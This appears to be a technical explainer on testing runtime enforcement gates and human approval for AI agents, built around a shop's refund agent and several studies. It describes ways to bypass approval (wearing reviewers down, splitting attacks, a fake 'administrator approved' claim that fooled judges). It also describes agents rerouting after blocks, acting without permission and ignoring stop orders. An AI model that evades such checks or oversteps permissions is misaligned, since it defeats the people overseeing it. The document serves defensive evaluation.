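Even a well-designed approval screen doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't read it. Before a user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of the 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Frequent approval is therefore weak evidence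 that users trust the agent.

Habitual approval also contributes to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 of which involved a problem with user review. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

In Microsoft's exercises, testers exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Some wore reviewers down with repeated requests. Others broke an attack into small steps that didn't seem to need review, or got the agent to act without triggering an approval request. The published account doesn't give a success rate, and the testers were trying to break the systems, so the exercises are weak evidence of how often approval fails in ordinary use. They do suggest that code, not the agent's model,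 should determine when a person has to approve an action.

The number of requests a person can judge well varies, but the shop can work out an upper limit. If a proper review takes two minutes, one employee can handle at most 240 requests in an eight-hour day. With 1,000 refunds a day, reviewing them all would take more than four full-time employees, while reviewing only the 5% that exceed the cap would take one employee less than two hours. The shop could also slip in a few requests that it knows should be rejected and count how many the reviewers approve.

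Reducing the number of requests doesn't help if the wrong ones remain. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who could send unlimited approval requests always got one approved eventually. Limits on repeated requests cut the attacker's success rate to between 45% and 60%. The approvers were simulated, so these rates don't carry over directly to people. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the system asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task, which would mean 750 requests a day at the shop if each refund were a task.

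A narrower form of "Always Allow" can remove some of them. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* restricts each standing permission to a limited scope, such as one folder or one company's email addresses, and participants granted these permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary interface. An employee at the shop could give standing approval for refunds of up to $60 on one faulty batch of kettles. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review that found permissions set in advance may not fit a later situation, so the shop should give each one an expiry date.

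### When the check is unavailable

If the policy engine crashes, the judge doesn't respond, or no reviewer is free, a gate that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open allows it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification fails closed in all these cases.

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue for tolerating more missed violations, because they think wrongly halting a workflow is often worse than occasionally missing a violation. Their monitoring framework checks the order of events. When a record arrives too late to put in order, the framework is designed to risk missing a violation rather than halt legitimate work by mistake.

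Whether failing open or failing closed does more harm depends on the rule. Suppose the engine that checks R2 is down for an hour, and the agent proposes 60 refunds in that time, two of them $50 over the cap. Failing closed delays 58 legitimate refunds, while failing open costs the shop $100. Failing open may be the better choice for a short accidental outage. But a customer who learned how to overload the engine could collect refunds without limit, so the shop should cap the total it pays during an outage and queue the remaining refunds.

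The checks for R1 and R3 should fail closed, because the shop can't take back an account record once a stranger has read it. But failing closed can break another rule. If the judge that reads outgoing email is down, the gate also blocks the confirmations that R4 requires for refunds already paid. To avoid this, the shop could have ordinary code fill in a fixed confirmation template from the payment record and send it to the customer's verified address without using the judge.

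## Testing whether enforcement prevents failures that static benchmarks miss

Once the shop has built its gates, it needs to know how much harm they prevent and how much ordinary work they stop. The easiest way to find out is a static benchmark. This tests a gate on fixed items, so its decisions can't change what the agent does next. For example, the shop could collect 500 old tool calls, have an employee label each one, and count how often the gate's decisions match the labels. The comparison of 23 judges on 132 fixed instructions was a static benchmark. In a closed-loop test, the agent runs with the gate switched on and reacts when the gate blocks a call.

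### What fixed items leave out

A benchmark that tests calls one at a time misses failures that build up over several steps, such as a second $120 refund to the same customer in one day. A benchmark that scores only the agent's answers misses damage to the shop's records. For example, the agent may refund the wrong order and then write "Your refund is on its way".

Testers can fix both problems without a live agent by using whole traces as test items and comparing the records at the end of each run with the correct ones. But a recording made without the gate can't show how the agent would react to being blocked. If the gate stops the $50 lamp refund, the agent might apologise or try store credit. In the recording, the refund went through, and every later step follows from that.

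### Two agents that differ only after a block

Ray proves that better statistics can't make up for this missing information. The proof compares two agents that make at most two proposals per run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The first proposal breaks a rule | 10% | 10% |
| The second breaks a rule, if the gate allowed the first | Never | Never |
| The second breaks a rule, if the gate blocked the first | Never | 50% |
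| Fewest false blocks per run if the shop accepts no violations | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a shop that accepts no violations has to block every first proposal. Nine in ten of those blocks are false, or 0.9 false blocks per run. Agent A then stops or does something harmless, which the gate can allow. Agent B tries something else that breaks a rule half the time, so the gate has to block that too, adding 0.5 false blocks per run.

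Without a gate, the two agents produce identical recordings and identical judge scores, so the shop cannot use these to determine which agent it has, however much data it collects.

A judge that scores everything the same can't identify violations, but the problem also occurs with a better judge. In another of Ray's examples, 40% of first proposals get a high score and the rest get a low one. Of the high-scoring proposals, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. The run ends if the gate allows the first proposal; if the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score.

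Suppose the gate blocks only high scores. In a static test on first proposals, violations would get through in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of runs. But 60% of the proposals that follow a blocked one are violations, and the gate allows them because their scores are low. This adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so the actual rate is 36%, three times the rate in the static test.

The gate can make fewer false blocks if it takes into account what it has already blocked in the run. In this example, a gate that does this can keep unsafe runs to 5% with 0.551 false blocks per run, compared with 0.863 for a gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. These figures are exact for the example but don't show how often real agents behave this way.

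### Running the agent with the gate on

Ray also tested gates on a live agent, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B) working on AgentDojo's tasks under prompt injection. A judge scored each proposed call, and the gate dropped calls that scored at or above a threshold. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.5, while the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7.

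| Condition, 949 runs each | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Strict gate | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, and the reduction was statistically significant in each of the three environments where attacks had succeeded. But it also interfered with tasks where it prevented no successful attacks. In the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

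The lighter gate reduced successful attacks on the Slack tasks from 25 to 11 in 105 runs, but its effect across all the environments was not significant.

The 78% is not a false-block rate, because AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded in a run but doesn't label each call as permitted or forbidden. Ray chose not to apply a run's label to all its calls, because a run with a successful attack also contains harmless calls. The percentage also rises each time an agent repeats a blocked call.

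To compare the conditions more precisely, Ray reran the 389 pairs of task and attack from the three environments where attacks could succeed.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without it | Attacks that succeeded only with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

If a gate had no effect, an attack that succeeded in only one condition would be equally likely to appear in either column. A split of 34 to 5 would then be very unlikely, while a split of 29 to 22 could easily occur by chance.

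Ray argues that a block can send the agent down a different path, on which another attack succeeds. At the shop, an agent that can't email a file to a stranger might look for another tool and read a second ticket that contains a hidden instruction. This probably happens, but chance must explain some of these cases. Without a gate, 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded in the first run and 38 in Ray's rerun. On the travel tasks, the lighter gate never blocked anything, yet successful attacks went from 8 to 9 and completed tasks from 15 to 13. Comparing two ungated runs pair by pair would show how many attacks succeed in only one of them by chance. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how many of the 5 or the 22 cases the gates caused.

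The static scores predicted the results with a live agent poorly. Gemma-2-9B, which did fairly well in the static test, didn't significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. On the banking tasks, it blocked up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs, and task completion fell from 41% to 33%. All three thresholds were high (0.90 or above), so a lower one might have stopped more attacks. The agent and the judges are also small, old models, and a stronger agent could react to blocks very differently.

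### Gates that raised task success

Both gates in the main experiment lowered the share of tasks the agent completed. In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues found that gates written in ordinary code raised it. They used the airline help desk from τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark Kamath and colleagues used to test Agent-C. The help desk's tools don't enforce the airline's policy, and software scores each run by the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task as well as breaking the policy. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance to get the task right.

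One of the four gates blocks cancellations that break the airline's rules on fares, timing and insurance. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Tasks completed without gates | Tasks completed with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
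| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The gates also made the weaker agent more consistent. It completed 8% of tasks in all five attempts without them and 26% with them.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 percentage points even though no gate had intervened, so that increase is presumably due to chance.

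In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The false information didn't affect the gate's decision because the gate checks the booking record and doesn't use the customer's statements. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted way to proceed and failed all five times.

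Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the correct solution to each task and found that the four gates differed widely in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. The researchers credit almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but the evidence is mixed. Removing it from a set of five gates lowered task success by only 2 points, and removing the passenger gate, whose nine blocks were all correct, raised task success by 4 points. Differences this small may well be noise.

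The gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the rules. In a retail version of the benchmark, completed tasks fell from 40 to 37 of 64, mostly because a bug in a gate blocked calls that the agent had already corrected. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the gate blocked nothing in 200 entries.

The gain also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks selected because they often led to forbidden actions, it was 30 points instead of 12.4. The tasks in WorkBench, a simulated office, rarely led the agent to break a rule, so only one of the five gates prepared for it blocked anything. Anyone who tests only with polite, simple requests may conclude that their gates make no difference.

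There are several reasons to be cautious about the gain. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks. The new random seeds don't test whether the gates would work on other tasks. The researchers also didn't check whether a firmer prompt would have helped as much. The gates return a reason with each block, so part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block itself. The gpt-5.2 result hasn't been replicated, and the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

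Adapting an existing benchmark to test enforcement can also cause scoring errors. The software that scores τ²-bench replays the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the database that has no gates, so a cancellation blocked during the test would have taken effect during scoring. The researchers had to remove blocked calls from the record first.

### Switching the enforcement layer off

Another way to test a gate is to switch it off and see what changes. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, did this with an assistant for the control room of the Greek electricity grid. The model chooses from nine approved tools, which retrieve data or run simulations and forecasts. A layer of ordinary code enforces four rules:

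- Only approved tools may run.
- A run may take at most five steps.
- Tools with side effects wait for the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results shown to the operator comes from the tools or from the checked request.

The researchers ran 118 tasks three times, with and without the layer.

| | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needing approval that went ahead without it | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
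| Runs that exceeded the step limit | 0 of 354 | 8 of 354 |
| Answers with all numbers supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

When they switched off only the approval check, all 45 runs again went ahead.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because it mostly confirms that the code works as designed. The 45 runs are 15 tasks repeated three times, and 12 of those tasks are ordinary requests for an action that needs approval. Once the model calls the tool and nothing checks for approval, the tool runs. The experiment does show that the model calls the tool every time and that no other part of the system would have stopped the call.

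It doesn't show that the approval prevented any harm. Test software stood in for the operator and approved the ordinary requests, so those actions went ahead even with the layer on. These tools run an outage simulation and forecasts, and none of them switches a real power line. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study next whether a human operator would spot a bad request.

The 1,416 runs with four different models produced no violations, as one would expect from checks that don't depend on the model. The tests also assume that nobody attacks the enforcement layer itself, so they can't reveal a way around it.

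When the researchers switched off the request format check, 18 of the 36 malformed requests still failed to run, so the check made a difference only for the other 18.

Switching off the list of approved tools let through nine calls to unapproved tools, but the calls had no effect because those tools didn't exist. To test the list properly, the researchers added a harmless tool that existed but wasn't on it. The layer blocked this tool, which ran only when the list was switched off. The shop could run the same test with a dummy payment tool that only writes to a log.

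In three runs of a longer test, the operator asked to simulate the failure of two power lines, but the model proposed simulating only one. The approval check worked, but the simulation was still wrong. A team that counted only violations of its approval rule would miss errors like this.

### Finishing the task and following the rules

A system can complete its tasks while breaking rules. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, give the example of a kitchen robot that has to put a mug on the table. The mug isn't in view, so the robot opens a cabinet without the supervisor's approval it needs, finds the mug and completes the task. The robot would get full marks on a test that measures only task success.

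The researchers ran four simulated systems through 125 household scenarios, 25 for each of five kinds of problem. Their governance score averages how well a system stays within its permissions, recovers from faults, copes with software upgrades, and remains accountable to people. The last column of the table covers only the permission scenarios.

| System | Tasks completed | Governance score | Unauthorised share of actions |
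|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions it can probably carry out | 89.6% | 0.72 | 4.7% |
| Aims only to complete the task | 89.6% | 0.58 | 34.1% |
| Writes code to combine actions | 88.0% | 0.64 | 34.1% |
| Aims to complete the task, with governance checks | 69.6% | 0.94 | 0% |

The first three systems score almost the same on task completion. The first violated far fewer permissions, even though it hadn't been given any. It avoided actions it hadn't learned to do well, and those were often the restricted ones.

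The governed system completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than the system that aimed only at completion. Nearly half of that gap comes from the 25 scenarios in which a person intervenes, for example by ordering the robot to stop. The governed system completed 52% of those tasks, while the other system never detected the orders and completed all of them. Counting completed tasks therefore penalises a robot for stopping when told to, even though it should get credit for doing so.

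The governance scores favour the governed system because its permission checker, fault detector, version checker and log closely match what the benchmark measures. Qin and colleagues also wrote the permissions that determine the right answers. They included the first and third systems partly to answer this objection, but both are simplified imitations of published designs (SayCan and Code as Policies).

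The overall score also includes an uninformative recovery component, on which all four systems scored 0.997 or more. The order of the systems stayed the same under three different weightings, but the separate counts are easier to interpret than the average. Those counts are enough to show the benchmark's main finding, that systems with similar completion rates can differ greatly in how often they break rules.

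### Evidence from logs and production incidents

The evaluation of MI9, the framework designed to avoid halting workflows by mistake even if it misses some violations, is weaker evidence because it used model-generated logs. Such logs can be used to test whether a monitor recognises a given pattern, but not to measure how often the pattern occurs in real use. They also can't be used to test how an agent would respond to an intervention, because its actions are already recorded.

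Production incidents are closer to what the shop needs to know about. In a 2026 study of 22 incidents, audits blocked regressions, or repeats of known failures, but did not predict new failures. Blocking regressions is useful, so the shop should add every incident to its tests. But passing those tests would show only that the known failures had not come back. For example, the tests would not have covered the store-credit gap in R2 until somebody thought of store credit.

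There is little independent evidence, because in all four experiments above the researchers tested gates they had built themselves. The second set of airline runs came from the same team as the first and used the same tasks and gates. Ray has released code, as have Mylonas and colleagues, so other teams could repeat much of their work. None of the four involved real customers or operators, so they don't show how much harm a gate prevents in ordinary use.

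### A test protocol for the shop

The shop can avoid most of the problems in these studies by running its own agent on copies of its own systems.

1. **Set the targets first.** The shop decides which miss rate and false-block rate it would accept. It also writes down which tools, records and other inputs the gate relies on.
2. **Collect three kinds of tasks.** Some are ordinary requests. Some tempt the agent to break a rule, such as a customer who has already received $180 today and wants another $50. The rest contain attacks, including false claims by the customer.
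3. **Keep some tasks away from whoever writes the gates.** These should include types of rule that the gates don't yet cover, such as a limit on changes of address.
4. **Run every task with and without the gate.** Both runs start from the same copy of the records and use the same model and settings. A second set of ungated runs shows how much the results vary by chance.
5. **Check the records after each run.** The tester compares refunds, emails and account access with what should have happened. Neither the agent's final message nor the gate's own log is enough.
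6. **Count the outcomes separately.** The shop needs the number of violations, the number of permitted actions that the gate blocked, and the number of tasks completed. Tasks that the agent should have refused or stopped need their own count.
7. **Switch off one check at a time.** If nothing changes, the test gives no evidence that this check adds anything.

Comparing the two runs of each task also reveals violations that occur only with the gate on. The shop should read those traces one by one, since the agent may have found another route, such as store credit.

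Step 3 tests how enforcement handles rules it wasn't built for. It will produce failures, because a gate for R2 can't enforce a limit on changes of address. A judge with a general instruction to protect customers might catch some of these failures, and a gate that blocks by default might stop them along with a lot of permitted work. The shop should report results for unseen rules separately, so that good results on familiar rules don't hide them.

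Some attacks should target the gate as well as the agent. Ray took 35 violations and added to each a short claim that an administrator had already approved it. With its threshold fixed at 0.5, Gemma-2-9B missed 22.9% of the violations without the claim and 80.0% with it. The miss rate rose significantly for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. It fell slightly for two Claude models, which may be chance. The experiment used only one wording, and an attacker who can try many may do better.

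Labelling takes the most work. To count false blocks, somebody has to decide whether each blocked call was permitted at that point in the run. An employee can do this for R1 and R2 from the records. For R3, two employees should label the same sample of emails without seeing the gate's decisions, because the error rate is unclear if people apply the rule differently.

The paired comparison is also less informative when violations are rare. Even if the gate prevents every violation and causes none, the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level until the ungated agent has broken the rule in at least six pairs. If the agent breaks the rule in 2% of ordinary runs, that would take about 300 pairs. The shop could get a result with fewer pairs by using tasks that tempt the agent to break the rule, but the violation rate on those tasks is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

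### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop runs its agent 300 times with the gates on and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *r* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>. The shop can look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

With no violations in 300 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, one per run, that could mean about ten violations a day. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a violation.

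Mylonas and colleagues apply the same formula to 590 clean runs of the main model and get a limit of about 0.5%. They note that this limit applies to their fixed set of tasks, not to live operation, because repetitions of related tasks aren't independent samples of real use.

If the shop's 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times, and each task always turns out the same way, the shop effectively has only 30 runs and the limit is about 9.5%. Real agents vary more than that, so the right figure is somewhere between 9.5% and the limit for 300 independent runs. In the airline experiment, going from 250 to 750 runs per condition left the confidence interval about 17 points wide, because the number of tasks stayed at 50. If the shop does another 300 runs, it will usually learn more from new tasks than from repeating the old ones.
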